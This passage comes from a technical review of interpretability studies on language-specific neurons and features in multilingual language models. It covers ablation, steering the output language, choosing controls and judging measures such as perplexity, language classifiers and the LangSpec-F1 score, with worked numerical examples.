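In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, removing the top two French features together raised the loss on French text by much more than the sum of their separate effects. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect roughly equaled the sum. Deng and colleagues conclude that a language's features work in synergy. One possible reason is that either feature alone can supply the French signal (an OR arrangement).

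But the loss can also behave this way when the effects of two features simply add up. Suppose the correct French word leads its only rival by 4 points in the model's raw scores, and each feature adds 3 points to that lead. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.02. Removing one feature cuts the lead to 1 and raises the loss by about 0.30. Removing both puts the correct word 2 points behind and raises the loss by 2.11, seven times as much, although neither feature compensates for the other. This happens because the loss barely changes while the correct word is far ahead and rises steeply once it falls behind. To show that the features do compensate for each other, an experimenter must measure the raw scores or check whether one feature becomes more active when the other is removed.

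Some of the selected features were shared by two languages. In layers 7, 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15, the second French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish. Deng and colleagues use this overlap to explain why ablating the French features considerably impaired Spanish in some layers but barely affected Japanese.

#### Filtering with random tokens

Wong, Siddique and Sajjad (2026), in *LangFIR*, select features without text in other languages. They noticed that many features active on text in one language respond to punctuation, spaces or symbols, which occur in every language. Sequences of random tokens should activate these general features too, so the method uses such sequences to filter them out:

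1. Take about 100 sentences in the target language, and for each one draw a sequence of similar length at random from the model's vocabulary.
2. Average the residual stream over each sentence or sequence, and pass the result through the SAE.
3. Keep the features that are active in at least a set share of the sentences (all of them, in the default setting).
4. Discard any feature that is active in at least the same share of the random sequences.

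In Llama 3.1 8B, step 4 removed nearly every candidate and typically left fewer than five features per language. Wong and colleagues then projected each language's top two features out of one layer at a time and measured the loss on 100 new sentences per language. Removing the Portuguese, German, Polish or Chinese features substantially raised the loss only in the matching language. The increases were generally larger in later layers, though less so for Chinese.

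The features were removed one after the other, which is exact only if their directions are at right angles. For example, suppose h = (3, 4) and the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The first subtraction gives (0, 4) and the second gives (−1.92, 1.44), so the component along the first direction is −1.92 instead of zero. Removing the plane that the two directions span would avoid this.

English was the exception, with almost no change in loss in most layers. Wong and colleagues suggest that English is mixed up with general concepts and spread over many features. The filter may also have discarded real English features, because random draws from the vocabulary contain many pieces of English words. Even the strongest English feature that survived had a mean activation near zero, so removing it probably changed little. The result therefore doesn't show that the model can write English without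 English-specific directions.

### When ablation changes little

A null result may mean that the model does not use the units, that the intervention hardly changed them (as with the English features in *LangFIR*), or that other units compensate. Measuring how far the activations moved can show whether the intervention was too weak. Compensation is harder to rule out, and the usual approach is to ablate more units together.

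*How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) divided neurons into language-specific ones, "language-related" ones that several languages share, and general ones. Switching off the first two groups together raised perplexity in the target language more than switching off the language-specific neurons alone. Although switching off more neurons is likely to do more damage in any case, the extra damage was not just a general decline, because switching off all of one language's shared neurons did not significantly affect the other languages. Testing only the language-specific neurons would have underestimated how much the model depends on the units active for the target language.

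### When ablation changes a lot

A large effect may mean that the model has lost control of its output language, but it may also mean that the model is broken. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*. They zeroed individual weights, not units, choosing the top 1% within a set that was important in every language they studied. The perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B on an English test set rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Guessing evenly among the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have given a perplexity of about 150,000, so the damaged model was confidently predicting the wrong tokens, not just missing information. Zeroing the top 1% of the weights important for a single language did more selective damage and left the model working overall.

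Measuring the loss in other languages will expose general damage of this kind. It won't show whether a model that has got worse only at Hindi has stopped choosing Hindi or has become bad at writing it. If every token belonged to exactly one language, we could split the loss on a Hindi token into two parts:

loss = −ln P(Hindi) − ln P(token | Hindi)

P(Hindi) is the total probability that the model gives to Hindi tokens. Suppose it is 0.95 before the ablation, and the ablation lowers the correct token's probability from 0.40 to 0.10. This raises the loss by ln 4, or about 1.39. If P(Hindi) has fallen to about 0.24, the whole rise comes from that fall, and the model is now likely to continue in another language. If P(Hindi) is still 0.95, the rise comes from the correct token's smaller share of P(Hindi), and the model is choosing the wrong Hindi words. The calculation works best for languages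 with their own script, because languages that share a script, such as Spanish and English, have many tokens in common.

Letting the model write freely is a more direct check, though the output can be ambiguous. When Tang and colleagues switched off the neurons for Simplified Chinese, LLaMA-2 70B answered a question about climbing Mount Everest in Traditional characters. It repeated its first sentence in English and put Latin letters inside the mountain's Chinese name. The answer still made sense and much of it was in Chinese, so a program that only identifies the main language could have recorded no change.

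## Steering the output language

Researchers can steer a model towards a target language by changing its activations. Some methods overwrite the activations of individual neurons with values typical of that language, some add to those activations, and others shift the whole residual stream.

### Fixing neurons at their usual values

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, adapted a method that Cuadros and colleagues designed for single concepts. They took each neuron's average activation on each of 3,000 texts, 500 in each of six languages, and measured how well that value alone separates the target language from the other five. They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring and 1,000 lowest-scoring neurons. The lowest-scoring neurons are consistently less active in the target language than in the other five, a pattern that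 LAPE misses. During generation, they held each of the 2,000 neurons at its median value on target-language texts.

In the first test, the models received only the marker that starts a text, with no prompt. Each model generated 100 random texts per target language, and a language-identification program classified each text by language.

| Model | No steering | Top 1,000 neurons | Bottom 1,000 neurons | Both |
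|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM-564M | 9.3 | 80.3 | 38.5 | 88.3 |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 12.3 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 92.7 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 14.5 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 |

*Percentage of texts in the target language, averaged over six languages.*

In some cases, the less active neurons strongly affect the output language. In BLOOM, fixing the top 1,000 neurons for Chinese produced Chinese in 1% of texts, while fixing the bottom 1,000 produced it in 89%.

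The LLaMA-2 average includes English, which the model wrote 83% of the time without steering. For the other five languages, steering raised the average from 0.8% to 25%. The result may be weaker partly because steering changed a smaller share of the model's neurons. Kojima and colleagues' counts put 2,000 neurons at 0.9% of the total in XGLM-564M but only 0.15% in LLaMA-2 7B.

Fixing more neurons generally raised the success rate until the two groups contained between 1,000 and 10,000 neurons each. Beyond that, the text got worse and eventually became incoherent. Even at the default setting, text in the right language could be poor. One Spanish sample from XGLM was just a list of South American countries, many of them repeated.

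### When the prompt already names a language

Kojima and colleagues then asked the models to translate English sentences into "a target language" without saying which. Fixing the German neurons in LLaMA-2 7B raised the share of German outputs from 0 to 66%. BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 2.6 to 17.7. In XGLM the German share rose to 38% but BLEU stayed at zero, and the model tended to write the word "Deutsch" instead of a translation.

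When the prompt did name German, LLaMA-2 7B wrote German 96% of the time without steering. Fixing the German neurons raised this to 99% but lowered BLEU from 32.8 to 24.4. Since the output language hardly changed, the drop in BLEU mostly reflects the damage that steering did to the translation.

When the prompt named an output language, fixing the neurons for a different language almost never overrode that instruction. When the prompt named German, fixing the Spanish, French, Japanese or Chinese neurons produced the steered language in at most 3% of outputs. When it named Japanese, however, fixing the Chinese neurons produced Chinese 96% of the time. Kojima and colleagues suggest that this is because Japanese and Chinese share more neurons in this model than other pairs do. Fixing the neurons was therefore often enough to set the output language if the prompt left it open, but usually not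 if the prompt named one.

### Adding to activations

Gurgurov and colleagues add to activations instead of overwriting them. For each neuron i associated with the target language, they add its average activation b_i in that language at every token:

a_i → a_i + b_i

Suppose a Hindi neuron averages 2 on Hindi text, and its values on three tokens of an English question are 0, 0.1 and 0.4. Overwriting each value with the average gives 2 for all three tokens. Adding the average gives 2, 2.1 and 2.4, which preserves the differences between the tokens. The two methods differ more on Hindi text, where addition raises a typical value from 2 to 4 and overwriting leaves it at 2.

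They asked Llama-3.1-8B six short questions, such as "Where are you from?", in 21 languages and tried to make it answer in a chosen language that the prompt did not mention. They compared addition with overwriting and with DiffMean, which adds the difference between the average activation in the target language and the average in the other 20. They also tried setting the activations of the question language's neurons to zero at the same time.

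| Method | Target language's neurons only | Question language's neurons also set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 43.3 | 55.4 |
| Overwriting | 32.8 | 42.8 |
| DiffMean | 37.5 | 51.2 |

*Percentage of answers in the target language, using the 5% of neurons with the lowest LAPE scores.*

Addition worked best, and suppressing the original language helped every method, but the best combination still failed almost half the time. It worked better for languages such as Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German than for those that probably had less training data. Gurgurov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the fluency of the answers closely, so the extra successes may have come with less fluent answers, which these percentages do not measure.

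### Amplification and a lenient score

Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, compared several values at which to set LAPE neurons. The best were each neuron's maximum and median over sentences in the target language. They report that these steered the model successfully in more than 90% of cases on average, but their measure of success is much weaker than a change in the output language. For a question in language k and neurons for language l, they compute

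δ = ln P(answer in l) − ln P(answer in k)

and count a success whenever δ rises. Suppose the English answer to a question has a probability of 0.5, and amplifying the Chinese neurons raises the probability of the Chinese answer from 0.0001 to 0.0002. This is a success, although the English answer is still 2,500 times as likely. When the team steered Gemma 2 2B from Indonesian to English, even setting the English neurons to zero scored 100%.

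They also tried replacing each neuron's activations with its maximum in the current sentence, or adding that maximum to them. When they steered away from Indonesian, replacing did slightly better than adding in all three models they tested, the reverse of what Gurgurov and colleagues found. Both methods did badly for some languages. Tamil scored about 1% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, probably because Tamil neurons barely activate on an Indonesian sentence, so their maximum there is close to zero. The value used for steering therefore has to come from text in the target language.

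Their translation tests show changes in real output, with results similar to those for LLaMA-2. When the prompt did not name the target language, amplifying the French neurons in SeaLLMs-v3 7B raised BLEU from 0.3 to 25.0. When the prompt named French, amplification lowered BLEU from 30.5 to 29.1. The effect was much smaller in Gemma 2 9B, which scored only 4.5 when steered without a named language, compared with 41.9 when simply told to write French.

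### Adding a direction to the residual stream

Other methods shift the residual stream along a direction associated with a language. The direction can come from SAE features, as in a method for Hindi and Spanish by Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026), whose text describes what the method "is expected to" achieve even beside its table of results. Srivastav finds a direction for each pair of languages without an SAE:

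1. Run 20,000 sentence pairs, for example in English and Chinese, through the model and record the residual stream at every layer.
2. At each layer, subtract the average vector μ and compute the first 150 principal components. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the vectors vary along them.
3. For each component, compute Cohen's d, the distance between the two languages' averages divided by the typical spread within a language.
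4. Keep the component with the largest d (ignoring its sign), point it towards the target language and scale it to length 1. This is the language axis, d̂.

Suppose the averages for English and Chinese are 8 apart on the first component, with a standard deviation of 8 within each language. Cohen's d is 1, and the languages overlap heavily. On the fifth component the averages are 3 apart, but the standard deviation is 0.5, so Cohen's d is 6. The method picks the fifth component because it separates the languages much more cleanly, although the vectors vary less along it. The axis leaves out any language information in the first component.

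#### What the strength means

To steer, Srivastav adds a multiple of the axis to the residual stream at one layer:

h′ = h + αΔd̂

Δ is the average distance between the two languages along the axis, and α is the strength. In the example Δ is 3, so a strength of 1 moves an average English vector to the Chinese average along that axis. A strength of 5 moves it by 15, which puts it 12 past the Chinese average, or 24 standard deviations.

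In Qwen 3.5-2B, the settings that worked well changed the residual stream by only about 10% to 40% of its length. A change of that size can still be extreme along the steering axis, which is one direction in a 2,048-dimensional space. Ordinary Chinese text differs from English along this axis by a strength of 1 on average. If switching the language takes a strength of 3 or 5, later layers respond to the direction, but the model may not normally choose Chinese by moving along it.

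#### English and Chinese

The prompts were sentences from FLORES, and the model responded to them as if a user had sent them. At layer 17 with a strength of 3, 94.9% of the characters in Qwen's responses to English sentences were Chinese. The comparison with random directions described earlier used a strength of 5. Steering in reverse at layer 20 with a strength of 2 removed all Chinese characters from responses to Chinese sentences.

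Steering from English to Chinese worked most reliably at layers 17 to 23, while layer 12 resisted it. Srivastav suggests that at layer 12 the model moves from general meaning to the grammar of a particular language, and that steering disrupts both, but the experiments don't test this explanation. The resistance isn't a general feature of language switching, because it didn't appear at layer 12 when steering from Chinese to English, and Llama-3.2-1B showed nothing comparable.

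The repetitive loops at the last layer probably occurred because no later layer can adjust the result, so a strong push raises the scores of the same tokens at every step. A gentle push did not have this effect. With a strength of 0.5 at layer 24, the output was 98.1% Chinese and its repetition rate was 0.036, slightly lower than the 0.043 at layer 17. Whether steering at the last layer produces degenerate output therefore depends on the strength of the push.

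#### English and Spanish

An axis between English and Chinese might control only the script. Srivastav therefore repeated the test on 100 pairs of sentences in English and Spanish, which share a script, and used a language-identification program to measure the probability that the output was Spanish. At layer 17 with a strength of 3, the average probability was 1.000, so an axis can control more than the script.

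The best layers for steering depended on the language pair and the direction. Steering from English to Spanish in Qwen worked at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21, but steering from Spanish to English worked mainly at layers 12 to 17. Some settings produced a mixture of languages. For example, one response to a Spanish sentence began "La statement you provided contains a factual inaccuracy" and continued in English.

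#### Changes in content

Srivastav concludes that steering changes the language while preserving meaning and the model's underlying behaviour. The study measures language and repetition, not factual accuracy, and its examples cast doubt on this conclusion. Given a Chinese sentence about Bob Dylan's Nobel Prize, the unsteered model correctly answers in Chinese that he won the 2016 prize for literature. When steered at layer 18, the model answers in English that he "was never awarded" the prize.

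The refusal that persisted after steering in Llama-3.2-1B is also weaker evidence than it appears. The prompt was a harmless FLORES sentence about mice that no longer had diabetes. At layer 5, the steered model still refused, but now in English and with an irrelevant reference to child abuse. In two other examples, both at layer 9, it stopped refusing and asked for more context. These examples show that steering can change the content of a response, but they are too few to show how often it does.

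### Removing the axis, and fallback languages

Srivastav removes the axis by projection, inserting an average instead of zero. The average covers both languages, so it lies halfway between English and Chinese. In Qwen, only removal at the last layer greatly reduced the Chinese output. In Llama-3.2-1B, removal at the last layer cut the share of Chinese characters from 93.4% to 26%. After last-layer removal, both models mostly wrote English.

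The way the axis is chosen may explain why earlier removals failed. Other principal components can also separate the languages, and removing one component leaves the others for later layers to use. The switch to English suggests that English is the default and that the model needs an active signal to write anything else. Srivastav attributes this to the dominance of English in the training data. This is plausible, though a point halfway between the languages on the axis may still favour English when the model computes its token probabilities.

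Gurgurov and colleagues gave 70 English questions to Llama-3.1-8B and suppressed the neurons of one widely used language after another to see which languages it would answer in instead. With English suppressed, a few answers came out in Spanish, French or Russian. Suppressing French as well shifted the answers mainly to Russian. After they also suppressed Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, the answers shifted to Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and suppressing German, Russian and Arabic led to answers in Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese. Some answers stayed in English throughout. Mistral-Nemo showed a similar pattern with a somewhat different order of languages.

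These fallbacks did not appear when the team set the neurons to zero, so it set them to −1 in Llama and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo. If the team changed the gate values that LAPE measures, ordinary text can't produce such values, because SiLU's output never falls below about −0.28. The order of the fallback languages may therefore depend partly on how the model responds to activations outside its normal range, so it is weak evidence of a fixed ranking inside the model.

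### Correcting wrong-language answers

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) studied wrong-language answers from Llama3-8B to prompts in 15 languages. Only 36.5% of the model's responses were in the right language on every line, compared with 96.8% for a version that other developers had tuned on multilingual instructions.

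They first tested how much the point where the language changes affects the rest of the response. In each faulty response, they replaced the first token in the wrong language with the token that the multilingual version generated for the same prompt. This raised the score to 68.9%, closing about half of the gap, which suggests that in many cases a single token determined the language of the text that followed. The score rose from 28.0% to 78.6% for Russian, but only from 33.0% to 50.0% for Turkish.

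Nie and colleagues then decoded the residual stream at each layer into likely next tokens, for prompts in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers whether or not the final answer was in the right language. Tokens of the target language overtook them in the last few layers only when the answer was in the right language.

To find the neurons involved, they scored each MLP neuron at the position just before the switch:

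importance = ln P(w | r + v) − ln P(w | r)

Here w is the token to be explained, r is the residual stream before the MLP block adds its output, and v is the neuron's contribution. Most of the 300 highest-scoring neurons in a response were in the final layers. The score is probably biased towards these layers, because it is calculated from the token's probability directly at the residual stream and excludes any effect that passes through later layers. But the layer-by-layer predictions independently point to the final layers too.

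Most of these neurons were much less important in the multilingual version of the model, and Nie and colleagues used this comparison to choose which ones to edit. They report that editing only 100 neurons substantially reduced wrong-language answers without harming general ability, and worked as well as multilingual tuning for most languages. This is evidence that a few neurons can strongly influence the output language. It is only weak evidence about LAPE neurons, because these 100 were chosen for their contribution to particular tokens, not for being active in one language.

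### Does steering improve performance on tasks?

Gurgurov and colleagues added target-language activations while models performed translation, question answering, reading comprehension and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither). Activating the neurons of the task's language typically helped, and activating those of related languages often did too.

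Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, found no such benefit. They trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral-Nemo to do a task in English, then tested them in other languages while overwriting the activations of the target language's neurons. On XNLI, a test of natural language inference, setting Llama's LAPE neurons to their mean activation changed accuracy from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese, from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi and from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu.

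The effects on XQuAD, a question-answering test, were larger and inconsistent. Setting the Chinese LAPE neurons in Llama to their mean cut exact matches from 56% to 10%, but doing the same with neurons chosen by another method raised them to 61%. Training only the language-specific neurons didn't help either, and gave about the same results as training random neurons.

Mondal and colleagues think that overwriting a neuron also removes information the task needs. They add that setting neurons to zero raises perplexity but does not harm task performance much. Their XNLI results fit this claim, but some of their XQuAD results do not. For example, zeroing the Vietnamese LAPE neurons in Mistral-Nemo cut exact matches from 39% to 13%.

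Gurgurov and colleagues give three reasons for the different outcomes: they tested more languages, added activations instead of overwriting them, and did not train the models on the tasks. The number of languages can't explain the disagreement on XNLI, because both teams tested Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu. The difference in training looks more important once we compare the scores before steering.

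| Model and language | Gurgurov and colleagues | Mondal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Vietnamese | 35.8 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.1, Hindi | 28.9 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.1, Urdu | 13.0 | 70.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo, Vietnamese | 33.4 | 80.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo, Hindi | 33.1 | 76.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo, Urdu | 32.7 | 66.8 |

*XNLI accuracy in percent, before steering. Guessing among the three options gives 33.3.*

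The untrained models were mostly guessing. Llama's 13.0% in Urdu is so far below chance that many of its answers probably weren't valid options. Steering could raise such a score simply by making the model answer in the required form more often.

The pattern of gains supports this explanation. Gurgurov and colleagues report that Hindi and Urdu improved unusually strongly, and that activating the neurons of almost any language helped. Their 21 languages did not include Urdu, so its improvement did not come from neurons selected for Urdu. They suggest that the neurons encode several concepts at once. A change in the form of the answers would explain the gains more simply.

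The difference between adding and overwriting may also matter, but neither team compared the two on these tasks. Rahmanisa and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, because they overwrote neurons in models they had not trained on the tasks. Overwriting the neurons of the task's own language changed average accuracy on three reasoning and knowledge tests by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, depending on the model and test, while overwriting another language's neurons lowered it by as much as 7.2 points. Overwriting therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy much, but it produced no large average gains even without task training. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to run both methods on the same models, before and after task training, and count invalid answers separately from wrong ones.

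## Choosing controls and measuring the effect

If a model stops answering in Hindi after a researcher zeroes 500 neurons, those neurons may have controlled the language, but zeroing another 500 might have had the same effect. Researchers test this with comparison interventions, called controls. They also need a measure that responds to a change of language but not to other changes, such as a loss of fluency, and all the common measures can mislead.

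### Random units

The basic control repeats the intervention on randomly chosen units, which should match the selected ones in number, layer and typical activity on the target language. Activity matters because zeroing a neuron removes its activation times its column of W₂ from the residual stream. Suppose the selected neurons average 2 on Hindi text, random neurons average 0.1, and the columns are equally long. Zeroing a selected neuron then removes a vector 20 times as long as zeroing a random one does, so the selected set could do more damage even if it had no special role in choosing Hindi.

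Verma and colleagues match only the number of neurons and draw their controls uniformly from the whole model. A uniform draw from Llama-3.1-8B would put about 25% of the neurons in the last eight of its 32 layers, whereas one of the LAPE selections described earlier has 67% there. With such a control, a difference in damage may come from which layers the neurons are in rather than from their association with a language.

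The random control described earlier from *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* is a closer comparison because it also matches the layers and the number of standard deviations each neuron moves. The random neurons did only about 1% as much damage as the selected ones, and the damage was not specific to any language. Over three draws in Llama-3.1-8B, they raised the loss by an average of 0.013 on both the target language and the others.

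Even this match is incomplete, because a shift of two standard deviations is 2 for a neuron whose standard deviation is 1, but only 0.2 for one whose standard deviation is 0.1. The selected neurons may therefore have changed the residual stream more than the controls did. This could explain part of the difference in effect size, but it doesn't easily explain why changing them damaged mainly one language.

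Researchers can also use a control that harms the model's overall performance equally. Cui and colleagues recommend this because a badly damaged model fails at everything, including the behaviour under study. For example, if zeroing 500 Hindi neurons raises the average loss over ten languages by 0.2, the researcher zeroes enough random neurons to raise it by the same amount. If the loss on Hindi rises much more when the Hindi neurons are zeroed, general damage can't explain the difference.

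### Random directions and several strengths

The equivalent control for steering adds a random vector of the same length, as Srivastav did for the language axis. This rules out that adding any vector of that length would change the language, but it is a weak test. In a residual stream with 2,048 entries, the cosine between a random vector and any given direction is typically about 0.02, so the random vector changes very little along the directions that later layers use most. Adding a vector for another language or for a topic is a stricter test.

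Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered 17 open models of 0.6 to 72 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris, each paired with a control such as Tokyo. A concept passed only if its direction made its words more likely relative to the control's words, the control's direction had the opposite effect, and random directions did not produce the effect. The same design would work for languages. A Chinese direction should favour Chinese over Spanish, and a Spanish direction should do the reverse.

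They also tested several strengths, which they defined as a fraction c of the length of the residual stream:

h′ = h + c‖h‖d̂

Without this scaling, the same strength setting is a different intervention in each model. In the Qwen3 models, the unscaled concept directions were 12% to 27% as long as the residual stream vector, depending on model size. With the scaling, the effect grew with strength, peaked and then declined as the text deteriorated. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards Paris at a strength of 0.2 moved an everyday story to a Parisian street, while a strength of 0.35 made the model repeat the word "Parisian". An experimenter who tries only one strength may find no effect or measure a model that no longer produces coherent text.

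The choice of layer matters just as much. When Wu and colleagues fixed the layer at two thirds of the model's depth and the strength at 1, the share of concepts that passed varied from 0.25 to 0.88 across five Qwen3 models. When they chose the layer and strength on some concepts and tested on others, the share ranged from 0.71 to 1.00, although this test also used more concepts. Choosing the best setting and reporting its result on the same prompts would have exaggerated the effect.

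### The same intervention on other languages

Zeroing a set of Hindi neurons should damage Hindi more than other languages. The usual test is a grid with a row for each set of neurons and a column for each language. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) uses such a grid for cultures and finds that zeroing random neurons has a negligible effect. Neurons selective for a culture but not for a language accounted for about 76% of the damage there from zeroing all culture-selective neurons. Subject matter can therefore affect the results, so the test texts, like those used for selection, should be translations of the same sentences. The grid should also include a language that shares the target language's script, such as Marathi for Hindi.

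The researcher needs to measure the loss on every language after zeroing each language's neurons, because any damage to the model raises the loss more on some languages than on others. Suppose zeroing the Hindi neurons raises the loss by 0.9 on Hindi and 0.3 on English. This suggests that the neurons are selective for Hindi only if zeroing the English neurons has a different effect. If it gives the same two increases, the model's performance on Hindi is simply easier to damage.

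Summary scores can hide effect sizes. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* divides the damage to the target language by the average damage to the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, neurons that both LAPE and the paper's own rule selected scored 203, while neurons that only the new rule selected scored 75. Yet the second group did slightly more damage to the target language, 0.295 compared with 0.265. The ratios differ so much because the average damage to other languages was about 0.001 for the first group and 0.004 for the second. Both values correspond to a rise in perplexity of less than half a percent. Reporting the two kinds of damage separately avoids this problem.

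### Repeated draws and new text

A single random set can be unusually harmless or harmful. In the word-order experiment by Verma and colleagues, the controls had perplexity ratios from about 0.95 to 1.06. Drawing several random sets shows how large a difference chance alone can produce. If the selected set were no different from a random one, it would do more damage than all of 19 random sets in only one experiment in 20, but more than all of three random sets in one in four. Testing more sentences measures each set more precisely but does not show how much random sets vary.

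The text used to select units should also be separate from the text used to test them. Wu and colleagues took single neurons that respond to a concept and measured how far apart their activations were with and without the concept. In one representative model, the separation was about 6 on the text used for selection but only about 2 on new text. Several concepts then did worse than meaningless ones made up for comparison.

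### Perplexity

A researcher can compute perplexity either on a fixed text or on the text the model writes, and a change of language affects the two differently. On a fixed Hindi text, a model shifted toward English assigns lower probabilities to the Hindi tokens, so perplexity rises. On the model's own text, perplexity can fall even though the model has stopped writing Hindi. If its earlier Hindi output had a perplexity of 20 and its English output now has a perplexity of 6, the ratio of new to old perplexity is 0.3.

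Verma and colleagues found a ratio of 0.31 for Hindi. A switch to English can explain this ratio only if they measured perplexity on the model's own continuations. But they describe the measure as perplexity on FLORES+ examples, which suggests they used a fixed text, and a switch to English should have raised perplexity on a fixed text.

The absolute values are also strange. Dividing the reported changes in perplexity by the relative changes implies that Llama-3.2-1B had a perplexity of about 2,400 on English before any intervention. Cui and colleagues measured a perplexity of 6.75 on English for the intact Qwen2.5-7B. The models and texts differ, but a gap this large is unexpected. The English continuations are good evidence that the language changed, but the ratio of 0.31 adds little to that evidence.

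Equal rises in perplexity don't always mean equal damage in two languages, because models often split words in less common languages into more tokens. If a Hindi word takes three tokens and an English word takes one, a rise of 0.1 in the loss per token adds 0.3 per Hindi word but 0.1 per English word. Measuring the loss per sentence on translations of the same text makes the comparison fairer.

### Character counts and language classifiers

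Counting characters is a simple way to detect a change between languages with different scripts, but it detects only the script. Hindi written in Latin letters counts as a switch to English, and Marathi counts as Hindi. An average also doesn't show how the languages are distributed. If 50% of the characters are Chinese, the model may have answered half the prompts in Chinese or mixed both languages in every answer.

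Language-identification programs can separate languages that share a script, but short answers give them less evidence, and mixed answers may have no single correct label. After one ablation by Verma and colleagues, the model continued a Hindi prompt by starting a word in Bengali script, finishing it in Devanagari and then switching to English. A single label would hide most of these changes. A program's probabilities are more informative than its labels. When *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* steered Llama-3.1-8B from Japanese to Chinese, the program labelled 95.5% of the outputs Chinese but gave Chinese an average probability of only 0.795.

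Language-identification programs typically assign a language even to nonsense. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) switched off 1,000 neurons in LLaMA3-8B that, on its account, move the model's internal representation towards the output language. Many of the outputs were gibberish, but some were coherent answers to the question in another language. Switching off a different set of 1,000 neurons produced only gibberish. A score based on how often the original language disappears would count all of these outputs as successes, although only the coherent answers show a change of language. The researcher therefore has to measure fluency separately and read some of the outputs.

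### Task accuracy

Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't show which language a model writes in, and accuracy may not show this even when the model writes out its working. In MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, the final answers are numbers, so a model that works out a French problem in English can still get full marks.

Accuracy also has to be compared with chance. Belebele, a reading test with 900 questions per language, has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 47.0% over seven languages in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*. Ablating the selected neurons lowered accuracy on the target language by 4.94 points, which is 22% of the model's 22-point margin over chance. The average effect on the other languages was close to zero.

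### How CRANE selects neurons

Le and Li designed CRANE to find neurons that a language depends on, not just those active in it. CRANE traces the model's output back with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides an output score among the components that produced it, layer by layer, while keeping the total constant. If two neurons contributed 7 and 3 to a token's score of 10, these numbers are their relevance, and the procedure then divides each number among the neurons in the previous layer.

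Each neuron receives one relevance value per text, which gives a distribution of values for each language. CRANE then computes the kurtosis of this distribution:

kurtosis = E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

Here R is the neuron's relevance, μ is its mean and σ is its standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a few values lie very far from the rest. CRANE rescales the kurtosis within each layer and selects neurons that score high on the target language and low on the others.

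Selecting neurons for high kurtosis weakens the link with necessity, because it favours neurons that matter a lot on a few texts over neurons that matter steadily. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on half of the Vietnamese texts and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. If its relevance is 1 on only one text in a hundred, its kurtosis is about 98. Le and Li treat the selected neurons only as candidates, and the evidence for necessity comes from zeroing them.

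### The LangSpec-F1 score

Le and Li summarize the results using the drop in accuracy on the target language (D), the largest drop on any other language (M), and the original accuracy on the target language (S). Any rise in accuracy counts as a drop of zero.

precision = D / (D + M)

recall = D / S

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The full formulas add a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Precision is high if the damage falls mainly on the target language, and recall is high if the damage is large. The table shows their results for LLaMA2-7B, including a control that zeroes the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same kinds of module.

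| Neurons set to zero | English (MMLU) | Chinese (C-Eval) | Vietnamese (Belebele) | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4579 | 0.3470 | 0.3722 | – |
| LAPE, English | 0.4576 | 0.3351 | 0.3711 | 0.0013 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 0.4553 | 0.3380 | 0.3833 | 0.0000 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 0.4589 | 0.3410 | 0.3778 | 0.0337 |
| CRANE, English | 0.3483 | 0.2801 | 0.2811 | 0.3328 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 0.3517 | 0.2816 | 0.2233 | 0.4747 |
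| CRANE, Chinese | 0.4366 | 0.3314 | 0.3344 | 0.0779 |
| Random, for English | 0.4249 | 0.3180 | 0.3678 | 0.1270 |
| Random, for Vietnamese | 0.4486 | 0.3269 | 0.3600 | 0.0603 |
| Random, for Chinese | 0.4375 | 0.3165 | 0.3600 | 0.1531 |

CRANE's Vietnamese neurons have the highest score. Zeroing them lowers Vietnamese accuracy from 0.3722 to 0.2233, so D is 0.1489. English falls by 0.1062 and Chinese by 0.0654, so M is 0.1062. Precision is 0.1489 / 0.2551 = 0.584, recall is 0.1489 / 0.3722 = 0.400, and the score is 0.475.

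CRANE's English and Vietnamese sets score well above the random ones, while all three LAPE sets score near zero. LAPE's Chinese set has a precision of 1 because performance in the other two languages improved slightly, but its recall is only 0.017. Le and Li conclude that CRANE isolates language-specific components more precisely than methods that select neurons by their activity.

#### What the table also shows

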